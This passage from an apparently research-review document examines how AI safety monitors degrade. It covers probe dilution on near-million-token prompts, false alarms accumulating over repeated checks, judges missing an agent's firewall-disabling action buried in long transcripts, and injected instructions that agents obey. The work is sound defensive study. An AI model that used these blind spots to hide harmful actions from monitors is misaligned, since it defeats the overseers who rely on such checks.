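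An attention probe uses a weighted average instead. It computes a value *v* and a relevance *r* for each token, and its score is the sum of e^*r* × *v* over all tokens divided by the sum of e^*r*. If the 50 harmful tokens each get 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the score reaches zero at 4,050 tokens instead of 250. The weighting delays the dilution, but the score is still −0.99 at 900,000 tokens.

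A probe that takes the highest token score avoids dilution, because the maximum stays at +4 however long the input is. But a single harmless token with a high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and longer inputs are more likely to contain one.

### How repeated checks multiply false alarms

Any monitor that checks the same task several times has this problem. If each check of a safe task has a probability *p* of a false alarm, it stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

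1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a false positive rate of 5% per check, 22.6% of safe tasks raise an alarm over five checks, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

Real checks are rarely independent, since a harmless task that looks suspicious at one step will often look suspicious at the next. Gao proves that if each of *n* checks has a false alarm rate of *p*, the rate per task lies between *p* and *np* (or 1, if *np* is larger than 1), however the checks depend on each other. The rate is *p* if all the checks raise their false alarms on the same tasks, and *np* if no task gets more than one. For ten checks at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. More data on single checks can't narrow this range, so an operator has to measure the rate per task directly.

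If a monitor runs ten independent checks per task, each check can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.51% to keep false alarms to 5% of tasks. If a probe takes the maximum score over 900,000 tokens, keeping false alarms to 1% of inputs means that only about one harmless token in 90 million can trigger one.

Repeated checks also give a monitor more chances to detect harm. A monitor that detects each harmful step 30% of the time will catch 83% of tasks with five such steps, if its misses are independent. But if a 100-step task has only one harmful step, the monitor gets one chance to catch it and could raise a false alarm on any of the other 99.

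Gao's results illustrate how holding false alarms per task constant can lower a monitor's recall as the number of attempts grows. An agent built on Qwen2.5 7B read tool results that contained an injected instruction, and a text-based monitor estimated whether the agent would obey it. Gao counted repeated attempts at the same task as one case and reset the threshold for each number of attempts, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of cases. With one attempt per case, the monitor caught 5 of the 14 cases in which the agent obeyed, but with ten attempts it caught only 2 of 38. When the false alarm limit was 10%, recall fell only from 64% to 58%, but the actual false alarm rate rose from 9% to 20%. Gao made this comparison after the main test, and the samples are too small to show how steep the decline is.

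### Probes on prompts of nearly a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues measured both problems in their probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on long prompts as well. They made the long prompts by combining a coding request or an attack with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

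The designs in the table differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. *MultiMax* has several "heads", each scoring every token in its own way, and adds up the highest score from each head. The *rolling attention* probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. The *moving average* probe keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and uses the highest value that average reaches.

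| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
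| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

All seven probes perform similarly on short prompts, missing 9 to 15% of attacks and flagging at most about 1% of harmless requests. On long prompts, the plain-average probe misses almost every attack, and MultiMax with 20 heads flags four out of five harmless requests. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks, as expected from dilution, although they write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

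Among designs that take a maximum, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 82.1% for the 20-head MultiMax probe, but only from 0.7% to 1.2% for rolling attention. Averaging over a window probably helps rolling attention because a single odd token has less influence on the score.

The researchers chose one threshold per probe using short prompts, so these error rates don't show whether the attention probe's ranking had decayed or its scores had only shifted. The choice of threshold clearly affects the error rates. In another analysis, the researchers gave missed attacks a fifth of their previous weight when selecting thresholds and training runs. For a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs, the share of missed attacks rose from 10% to 24% on short prompts and from 5% to 30% on long ones. An operator who had looked only at short prompts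 would have underestimated how many more attacks the stricter threshold would miss on long ones.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, so the activations did contain the necessary information. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such long inputs don't fit in the chips' memory. Rolling attention worked nearly as well without any long training data.

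Different designs did better on conversations of several turns, which are another length regime. The plain average missed 63% of attacks that developed over a conversation. The moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, while the plain average flagged 8%. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 61 of these harmless conversations, but the difference is too large to be chance.

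The researchers tested their two-threshold system, or *cascade*, on the same long and short prompts. In a cascade, a language model classifies the cases that fall between the thresholds. The version with the lowest error sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and did better than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars overlap. Another version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

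A cascade can't fix dilution in its probe, because a long attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the language model. If the probe instead scores harmless long prompts too high, it sends many of them to the language model, and the cascade saves much less computation. The language model must also work well on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones.

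### Language-model judges on long transcripts

Language models in general get worse as their input grows, which could affect a judge even though it doesn't average token scores. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that performance falls with input length, often unevenly, even on tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words. The term "context rot" comes from a Hacker News comment that Willison (2025) recorded.

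*Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) tests whether this affects judges that monitor coding agents. Transcripts of these agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely include any over 100,000. Martin and Roger asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to read a transcript and say whether the agent had done anything harmful. In one test, the agent disabled a firewall, a subtly dangerous action, and the researchers placed harmless transcripts before it or both before and after it. In the other, they added one obviously harmful command to a long, otherwise harmless transcript.

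The judges missed the subtle actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than in the original transcript alone. The effect on recall depends on the judge's original miss rate. A 30-fold increase from 2% and a twofold increase from 30% would both produce a 60% miss rate. Obvious commands also became much harder to detect, and no judge caught all of them at the longer length.

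Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the false positive rate precisely. The judges answered only yes or no, so there is no AUROC either. If the judges also raised fewer false alarms on long transcripts, part of the loss was a general shift towards "no", and prompting them to be more suspicious could recover some of it. If false alarms stayed level or rose, the judges had become worse at telling harmful transcripts from clean ones. These missing measurements also make it risky to rank the three models against each other. Each model's results at different lengths are easier to compare because its prompt stays the same.

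Detection depended on the position of the harmful action as well as the total length, and judges did worst when the action was in the middle. With harmless activity on both sides, detection of the subtle action fell as low as 5% for a model without extended reasoning, but fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. The models could identify an obvious command when the transcript ended right after it, but often missed it when a lot of other text surrounded it.

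Several remedies helped in part:

- **More reasoning** usually raised recall. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on subtle actions that came after a long harmless stretch, and Opus 4.6 didn't use the larger budget it was given.
- **Reminders** after each tool call, telling the judge to look for harmful actions, improved detection of the obvious commands. They didn't help with subtle actions that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side.
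- **Repeated checks** read the transcript up to a given action, then again up to a later one, so that each action is near the end of the text at some point. More frequent checks caught more.
- **Fine-tuning** GPT-4.1 on transcripts with inserted commands greatly improved its results on similar insertions, but brought no statistically significant gain on the subtle actions. Training on artificial business logs made it worse at detecting those.

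False alarms accumulate when a judge checks a session repeatedly. A judge with a false positive rate of 2% that checks a session 20 times will flag 33% of safe sessions if the checks are independent, and anywhere from 2% to 40% if they are not. The checks share most of their text, so the real figure is probably well below 33%, but an operator would have to measure it on whole sessions. All three companies have since released newer models, which may degrade less on long transcripts.

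### When confidence becomes informative during a task

Operators of AI agents want to stop a failing attempt before it uses up its budget. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty signals are good enough for this. They gave a search engine and a tool for reading web pages to five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Each model made eight attempts at each question, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

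When the task was complete, low stated confidence predicted a wrong answer with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, its AUROC was only 0.60, and none of the four signals based on token probabilities did better. Every signal was still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Li and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each of the 15 pairs of model and benchmark before averaging, so differences between benchmarks can't explain these results.

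The difference matters at the thresholds an operator might use. Raising an alarm whenever confidence was below 80% halfway through an attempt caught 62% of the failing attempts, but only 68% of the alarms were correct. That is hardly better than flagging attempts at random, since 62% of all attempts failed. When the same threshold was applied at the end of each attempt, 95% of the alarms were correct, but they caught only 46% of the failures.

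Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to *path switching*, in which an agent gives up one line of search and tries another. One BrowseComp question required the agent to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and finally combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these four searches, then rose to 95% when it found the right person. The low figures were reasonable assessments of searches the agent was about to abandon, but they were poor predictors of the outcome.

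The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' reasoning for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp attempts, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. A comparison with human annotations showed that almost every switch this method found was real, but that it missed about a quarter of real switches.

Difficult questions could produce the same pattern, if they both cause more switching and make confidence less informative. Li and colleagues therefore divided GLM-4.7's BrowseComp attempts by how many of the eight attempts at each question succeeded:

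| Questions | Successes out of 8 | Attempts with a switch | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0–2 | 95% | 0.490 | 0.742 |
| Medium | 3–5 | 86% | 0.539 | 0.821 |
| Easy | 6–8 | 64% | 0.567 | 0.766 |

Confidence became more informative after the last switch in all three groups, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. But steps after the last switch come later in the attempt, when the agent has gathered more evidence, and confidence might become more informative at that stage even without a switch. Comparing attempts with and without switches at the same point in the task could separate the two explanations. An operator also can't use the last switch as a signal during a task, because they can't yet tell whether another will follow.

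The wording of the confidence prompt may also be part of the problem. In the main experiment, the prompt before each tool call asked how likely that step was to return useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues tested two other prompts with Qwen3.5 122B that asked for the probability of reaching the right answer, and the pattern was similar. But both prompts still asked about continuing on the current path, and an agent may correctly rate that path as hopeless and then succeed on another.

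*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that long contexts also lead search agents to give premature, uncertain answers. This may partly explain why low confidence at the end predicts failure well.

### Token signals that reverse over a whole attempt

Several signals based on token probabilities reversed for one of the five models, DeepSeek-V3.2. When Li and colleagues averaged token entropy over all the steps of an attempt, its AUROC for predicting failure with Qwen3.5 122B was 0.743 on BrowseComp, 0.699 on BrowseComp-zh and 0.675 on Humanity's Last Exam. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 0.376, 0.268 and 0.331, so its failed attempts tended to have lower average entropy than its successful ones. Each benchmark provided more than 1,200 attempts per model, which makes chance an unlikely explanation even though attempts at the same question aren't independent.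 The cause is unclear. An operator who validated this signal on Qwen and then switched to DeepSeek would have a monitor that tended to rate successful attempts as more likely to fail than failed ones.

The number of steps may explain some other results. With Qwen3.5 27B on BrowseComp, the highest entropy at any step had an AUROC of 0.702, and the lowest had an AUROC of 0.373. An attempt with more steps has more chances to include both very high and very low entropy. If failed attempts are longer, length alone could produce both figures, much as response length can inflate the apparent quality of an uncertainty signal. Comparing these results with a monitor that only counts steps would show how much information entropy adds.

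### Stopping early or starting again

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on an agent's stated confidence. One method pauses the agent whenever its confidence drops below 80% and tells it to reflect and make a new plan. The other lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is below 90%, with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models and on all three benchmarks. But the restarted agent also has an answer to rule out, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from waiting for a better signal.

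The case for waiting is weaker in other kinds of task. The researchers tested three of the models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence at different stages. The figures for research tasks are averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Task | 20% | 50% | 70% | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
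| GLM-4.7 | Command line | 0.660 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Research | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Command line | 0.760 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Research | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Command line | 0.674 | 0.655 | 0.710 | 0.851 |

Confidence was more informative early in the command-line tasks for all three models. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files and settings, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a fruitless search. Agents also switched paths less often in these tasks, about twice per attempt on average. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, and their difficulty may vary more, which would make failures easier to predict from the task itself.

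Monitoring by another model may also reveal failing attempts earlier than the agent's stated confidence does. GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp attempts and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the attempts, its AUROC was 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. On completion, stated confidence was better, at 0.933 against 0.806. But repeated failed searches are common on hard questions, so GLM-5.1 may partly have detected hard questions, as Bulut's probes did.

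### Where length does little harm

Some monitors remain reliable because they judge one action at a time. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) presents a detector for tool calls in which an agent makes up a detail, such as a travel date the user never gave. The detector, a small add-on to the agent's own model, processes the call as the agent writes it and identifies the invented detail before the call runs.

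When the test calls were split into quarters by length, the detector's AUROC on Qwen3 4B was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter. It was 0.865 in the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 calls, so the drop could be chance. These calls had 51 to 854 characters, so the result is not evidence about prompts of a million tokens. A split by conversation length is more relevant to agents. The AUROC was 0.959 in conversations of up to three turns and 0.982 in the longest group, which went up to 27 turns.

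The detector also has an easier task than a signal that must predict midway through an attempt how it will end, because the detector's evidence is recent and in one place. Before the agent wrote the details of a call, the detector gave an average probability of under 20% that the call would contain an invented detail. The probability jumped to 95% as soon as the agent wrote the name of the field it was about to invent.

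A change of domain can reduce the detector's performance more. The version for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model had an AUROC of 0.926 on new tasks from the same source as the training data, but only 0.649 on ToolAlpaca, a separate set of tasks covering 50 categories of real-world software tools.

Length may even help monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that reasoning models become less able to control what they write in their reasoning as it gets longer, which should make it harder for them to hide something from a monitor.

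Even if a detector is equally accurate at every step, longer tasks give it more chances to block a correct call. When Vijayvargiya and Lokesh let their detector block calls in live conversations, it blocked 2.9% of correct calls on tasks from the same source as its training data and 13.2% on ToolAlpaca. If these errors were independent, a task with ten correct calls would have a 25% chance of at least one wrongful block at the lower rate and a 76% chance at the higher one.

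## Why a good average can fail at a strict false-alarm limit

Long tasks are one reason to keep a monitor's false positive rate (FPR) very low, and the usual rarity of harmful requests is another. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5%. Out of a million requests, it catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also flags 49,950 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the FPR would have to be about 0.08%.

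Under a strict false-alarm limit, only the highest scores raise an alarm, and a monitor that ranks cases well overall can rank those high-scoring cases badly. The operating point is therefore another regime in which a monitor's validity can change, and the operator chooses it.

### Two ROC curves that cross

The table describes two invented monitors. Each ROC curve is a straight line between the points shown.

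| FPR | Recall, monitor X | Recall, monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **AUROC** | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Monitor Y has the higher AUROC, but at an FPR of 1% it catches only a fifth as many unsafe cases as monitor X. Their ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 14%, so Y is better only if the operator can tolerate a higher FPR than that.

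Y has the higher AUROC because AUROC averages recall equally over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs up to 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. In an extreme example, 2% of the safe cases might score above every unsafe case while the other 98% score below every unsafe case. The AUROC would be 0.98, but recall would be zero at an FPR of 1%.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) notes that ROC curves that behave differently can have the same AUROC, so it also compares detectors at a target false-positive rate. AUROC remains the standard measure partly because comparing whole curves is cumbersome when there are many models, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) explains.

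### Classifiers that reason before they decide

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model is a better monitor when it writes out its reasoning first. In one task, the models decided whether a user's request or a model's reply was unsafe. In the other, they decided whether an answer was faithful to the documents supplied with it. The researchers ran five general-purpose models, three reasoning models and three fine-tuned classifiers, each with and without reasoning. In both modes, the score was the probability of the verdict "unsafe" (or "unfaithful") relative to the opposite verdict.

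Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it lowered average recall at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). The contrast was sharpest for a safety classifier that the researchers fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. The figures below are averages over nine test sets.

| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, reasoning | Recall at 1% FPR, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
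| After fine-tuning | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

At the strict false-alarm limit, the fine-tuned classifier's more accurate mode catches about a third as many unsafe cases as its other mode, so an operator who chose by accuracy would pick the wrong one for that limit. Most of this gap appeared only after fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, so reasoning does not always cause a gap this large.

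Accuracy is misleading here because it is measured at a different operating point from the strict false-alarm limit. With the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned classifier caught 76.9% of unsafe cases when it reasoned, but it also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. On XSTest, one of the test sets, it caught 97.4% of unsafe replies at a false-positive rate of 17.9% but only 2.6% at a rate of 5%, which is close to the extreme case above.

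AUROC can also hide a loss of recall at a strict false-positive limit. For Qwen2.5 32B, average AUROC was 0.882 with reasoning and 0.879 without, but recall at 1% FPR was 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without. At 15% FPR, recall was 78.1% in both modes. The higher average AUROC with reasoning comes from one test set, where reasoning led by 0.11. It was level or slightly behind on the other eight, so the averages alone don't show that the ROC curves cross. On BeaverTails, for example, AUROC was 0.884 with reasoning and 0.899 without, while recall at 1% FPR was 8.9% with reasoning and 29.0% without. A small difference in AUROC can therefore accompany a threefold difference in recall even when the curves don't clearly cross. For Qwen2.5 7B, the curves do cross within one test set, SafeRLHF, where reasoning raised AUROC from 0.742 to 0.759 but lowered recall at 1% FPR from 10.7% to 4.8%.

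### How confident mistakes use up the limit

Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to the effect of reasoning on confidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, many scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to be less certain.

Recall at a given FPR depends only on the order of the cases, so extreme scores do no harm by themselves. Recall falls when some safe cases move up among the most suspicious unsafe ones. Suppose a monitor without reasoning flags 150 of 1,000 safe cases at its default threshold of 0.5, but only ten of them score above 0.8, along with 40% of the unsafe cases. At a threshold of 0.8, it meets a 1% limit with a recall of 40%. With reasoning, it flags only 50 safe cases at the default threshold, but all 50 score above 0.99, evenly mixed with 80% of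 the unsafe cases. The limit still allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to exclude 40 of the 50 safe cases, along with four fifths of the unsafe cases mixed with them. Recall falls to 16%, even though reasoning cut false alarms at the default threshold from 150 to 50.

The researchers cut the reasoning short after each token and asked for a verdict, to see how the confidence builds up. For one safe request, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning continued. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily towards 100%. Some rise was inevitable, because a case counts as a false alarm only if its final probability is above 50%. Comparing scores with and without reasoning gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on selecting the mistakes.

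The explanation also fits an exception found on CovidQA, a set of questions about medical research. There, the reasoning model QwQ 32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) with reasoning and 26.6% without. Its FPR at the default threshold was only 2.4% with reasoning, so it made few confident mistakes that would count toward the 1% limit.

One remedy is to average the scores from the modes with and without reasoning, which raised recall on CovidQA to 79.2%. On the safety test sets, this average matched or beat both modes at 1% FPR for three of the five general-purpose models, but did worse than the mode without reasoning for the other two. It also requires running the model twice. Another remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. This raised QwQ's recall with reasoning on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations, from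 21.5% to 40.1%, but the mode without reasoning still did better overall.

Asking the model for a confidence from 0 to 100 did not help. With reasoning, QwQ's average recall on the safety test sets at 1% FPR was 15.5% using stated confidence and 16.8% using token probabilities. Without reasoning, it was 10.0% and 30.6%. The two kinds of score ranked cases similarly overall, but ties in stated confidence again limited the choice of threshold, and recall using stated confidence was zero on several test sets. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

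### Default thresholds with opposite errors

Many language-model moderators answer only "flag" or "do not flag", so the model's default behaviour sets the operating point. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured how much these defaults differ. The benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, half of them harmful, and gives every model the same items and instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
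|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Gemma and Qwen have similar accuracy, but Gemma's errors are mostly false alarms and Qwen's are mostly missed harmful items. The contrast is greatest between Llama, which flags almost everything, and OLMo, which misses more than half of the harmful items. None of the five models has a false-positive rate near 1%.

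Hu also tested four moderation classifiers. All four made fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses are outside its intended task.

The best moderator depends on how common harm is and how serious each type of error is. If 5% of items are harmful and both types of error count equally, OLMo scores best under Hu's formula. Out of 100 items, it makes about 9.3 false alarms and 2.7 misses, or 12 errors in total, but a moderator that never flagged anything would make only five. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 50 for flagging nothing, about 36 for OLMo, and only about 30 for Gemma, because Gemma misses so few harmful items.

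Hu concludes that the choice of model determines the balance between false alarms and misses. That is true only if the operator keeps the default threshold. Each model also gives a probability for "flag", and the operator could set a cutoff on it. The table therefore doesn't show which model would catch the most harm at the same FPR. The defaults aren't entirely stable either. Hu tested four models on three datasets after swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The direction of error reversed in four of the 12 combinations, all with Gemma or OLMo.

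### Four tests of probes as alarms

A deliberately chosen threshold may meet the false-alarm limit on one set of cases but not on the next. Gao tested this in four settings by choosing thresholds on one set of cases and applying them to another. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only the visible text with one that also used a model's activations.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC, text | AUROC, text and activations | Recall at 5% threshold, text | Recall at 5% threshold, text and activations |
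|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.957 | 38% | 64% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.935 | 61% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.786 | 0.799 | 5% | 3% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.850 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, activations added 26 percentage points of recall for high-stakes requests (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and 11 points for refusals (8 to 14). At a 10% false-alarm limit, the gains shrank to 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain was no longer statistically significant. Neither monitor reached 80% recall, the minimum Gao had chosen for this project, though that is not a general standard.

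In the third setting, a probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would obey the injected instruction. At Gao's threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, however, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed.

The contrast is partly due to the two figures using different units. Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts by the agent (*rows*) but counted alarms over tasks, each with ten planned attempts. False alarms accumulate over a task's attempts, so the two figures measure different things.

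The threshold was also too high for the test cases. Neither it nor the threshold for a 10% limit raised a false alarm on any of the 75 tasks with a safe attempt, and the 10% threshold caught 4 of the 38 unsafe tasks. A lower threshold might have caught more without exceeding either limit, so the zero detections reflect a badly placed threshold as well as any weakness in the ranking.

By contrast, other monitors in the same setting exceeded their false-alarm limits. At thresholds meant for 10% false alarms, a probe that read only the last token of the request raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 tasks (18.7%), and the monitor that combined the probe's signal with the text did so on 15 (20.0%). The tasks used to set the probe's threshold evidently differed from the test tasks, since 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if both sets had come from the same distribution.

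Results also varied widely with the definition of a case. When Gao used one attempt per task instead of ten, the text monitor's recall at the 10% threshold ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt he used. Few tasks remained in each comparison, so chance accounts for some of the range. The text monitor's false alarms were also uneven across tasks. At the 5% limit, both came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where its FPR was 14%, compared with 3% overall.

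Gao also trained one refusal monitor to rank cases well at FPRs up to 10%. The alarm improved at the 10% threshold, where recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR fell, even though AUROC dropped from 0.934 to 0.918. However, a similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, and Gao had seen the test results before trying either.

These tests don't show that activation probes generally fail as alarms. The injected-instruction setting had 38 unsafe tasks, two fewer than the minimum Gao set in advance. It also used only one attack on one 7-billion-parameter model. Gao analysed the first two settings after earlier results on them were known, and didn't measure the cost of human review in any of the four.

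### Why a 5% limit needs at least 59 safe cases

In the fourth setting, the web agent, Gao set no threshold because there were too few safe cases to set one reliably. The minimum number of safe cases needed can be found with a short calculation.

Let *t* be the score that exactly 5% of all safe cases exceed. An operator has *m* independent safe cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them, so that only higher scores raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR) will be above 5% only if this threshold is below *t*, which happens when all *m* cases score below *t*. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95^*m*. To be 95% confident that the FPR is within the limit, the operator needs 0.95^*m* to be at most 0.05. This requires *m* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so the operator needs at least 59 cases. With 58 cases, the risk of exceeding the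 limit is still 5.1%.

For any limit α and any accepted risk δ of exceeding it, the minimum is

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| FPR limit | Safe cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The web-agent setting had 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a 10% false-alarm limit, so its monitor raised no alarms. Gao does not count the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success.

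An operator with only just enough safe cases gives up recall in exchange for certainty about the false-alarm limit. With 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest safe score, and the FPR will average 1/60, or 1.7%, instead of the permitted 5%. For high-stakes requests, Gao had 69 safe cases, and the combined monitor's FPR in the test was only 0.7%, so its recall of 64% is lower than it could be at an actual FPR of 5%. For refusals, Gao had 372 safe cases and could use the 12th-highest score as the threshold, and the FPR was 2.4%.

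The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. Ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten independent cases. The injected-instruction setting had 100 safe cases, enough for both limits, but still produced nearly twice the permitted false alarms at the 10% limit. An operator who wants a separate guarantee for each regime needs the minimum number of safe cases in every regime.

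### How a fixed error budget moves errors to hard cases

Even when a threshold meets its limit exactly, the errors can be unevenly distributed. Xiang, Yu and Xu (*When accuracy hides risk*, 2026) studied this in software that watches videos of keyhole gallbladder removal. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should expose the anatomy well enough to avoid cutting the bile duct by mistake. The software either confirms that the view is sufficient or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. The dangerous error is confirming an insufficient view, so the limit applies to missed unsafe cases instead of false alarms, but the arithmetic is the same.

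Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and a majority vote on each of three anatomical criteria determined the label. Of 700 videos used for development, 495 were labeled insufficient. In 135 of these, which the researchers call *disputed*, one of the three experts had judged the view sufficient. The other 360 were clear.

The researchers compared 11 versions of the software, each with a threshold at which it confirmed about 10% of all insufficient videos. Versions with a higher AUROC tended to confirm more of the disputed videos (rank correlation +0.89) and fewer of the clear ones (−0.76). The first correlation is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.92) because all 11 versions used the same videos.

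The pattern follows from holding the total number of errors fixed. A limit of 10% allows about 50 wrong confirmations among the 495 insufficient videos. Suppose 22 of these errors are on clear videos (6% of that group) and 28 are on disputed ones (21%). If better software halves the errors on clear videos to 11, and the operator lowers the threshold until there are 50 errors again, 39 of them must be on disputed videos (29%). This happens because the operator has used the improvement to confirm more videos of every kind, not because the software has become worse at judging disputed ones. The extra errors occur where sufficient and insufficient views look most alike.

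Xiang and colleagues prove a stronger result for panels chosen at random from a larger pool. A video that more experts in the pool would approve is more likely to be sufficient and, if it is insufficient, more likely to be disputed. Ranking videos by the share of experts who would approve them therefore confirms the largest number of sufficient videos at a fixed overall error rate, but also the largest number of disputed ones. By this argument, even software that knew every expert's opinion would need a separate limit for disputed videos.

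The researchers fixed their thresholds before they downloaded the labels for 300 further videos. The standard threshold wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 insufficient videos (10.5%), almost exactly the intended rate. These were 8 of the 39 disputed videos (21%) and 17 of the 199 clear ones (9%). With so few disputed videos, the true rate for them could be anywhere from 9% to 37%. The less accurate of the two versions tested confirmed 12 disputed videos, so the trend with accuracy did not reappear. The theorem about accuracy covers only versions that differ in how much noise they add to the same judgement, and these two differed in other ways.

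Confirming a disputed video may not be a mistake, because one expert in three agreed with the software. Under the researchers' statistical model of the votes, most experts in the whole pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos that software of about this accuracy confirms. With ideal software, that share would fall to 23%, and the errors would mostly be disagreements among experts. A surgeon would still receive confirmations that many experts would refuse to give.

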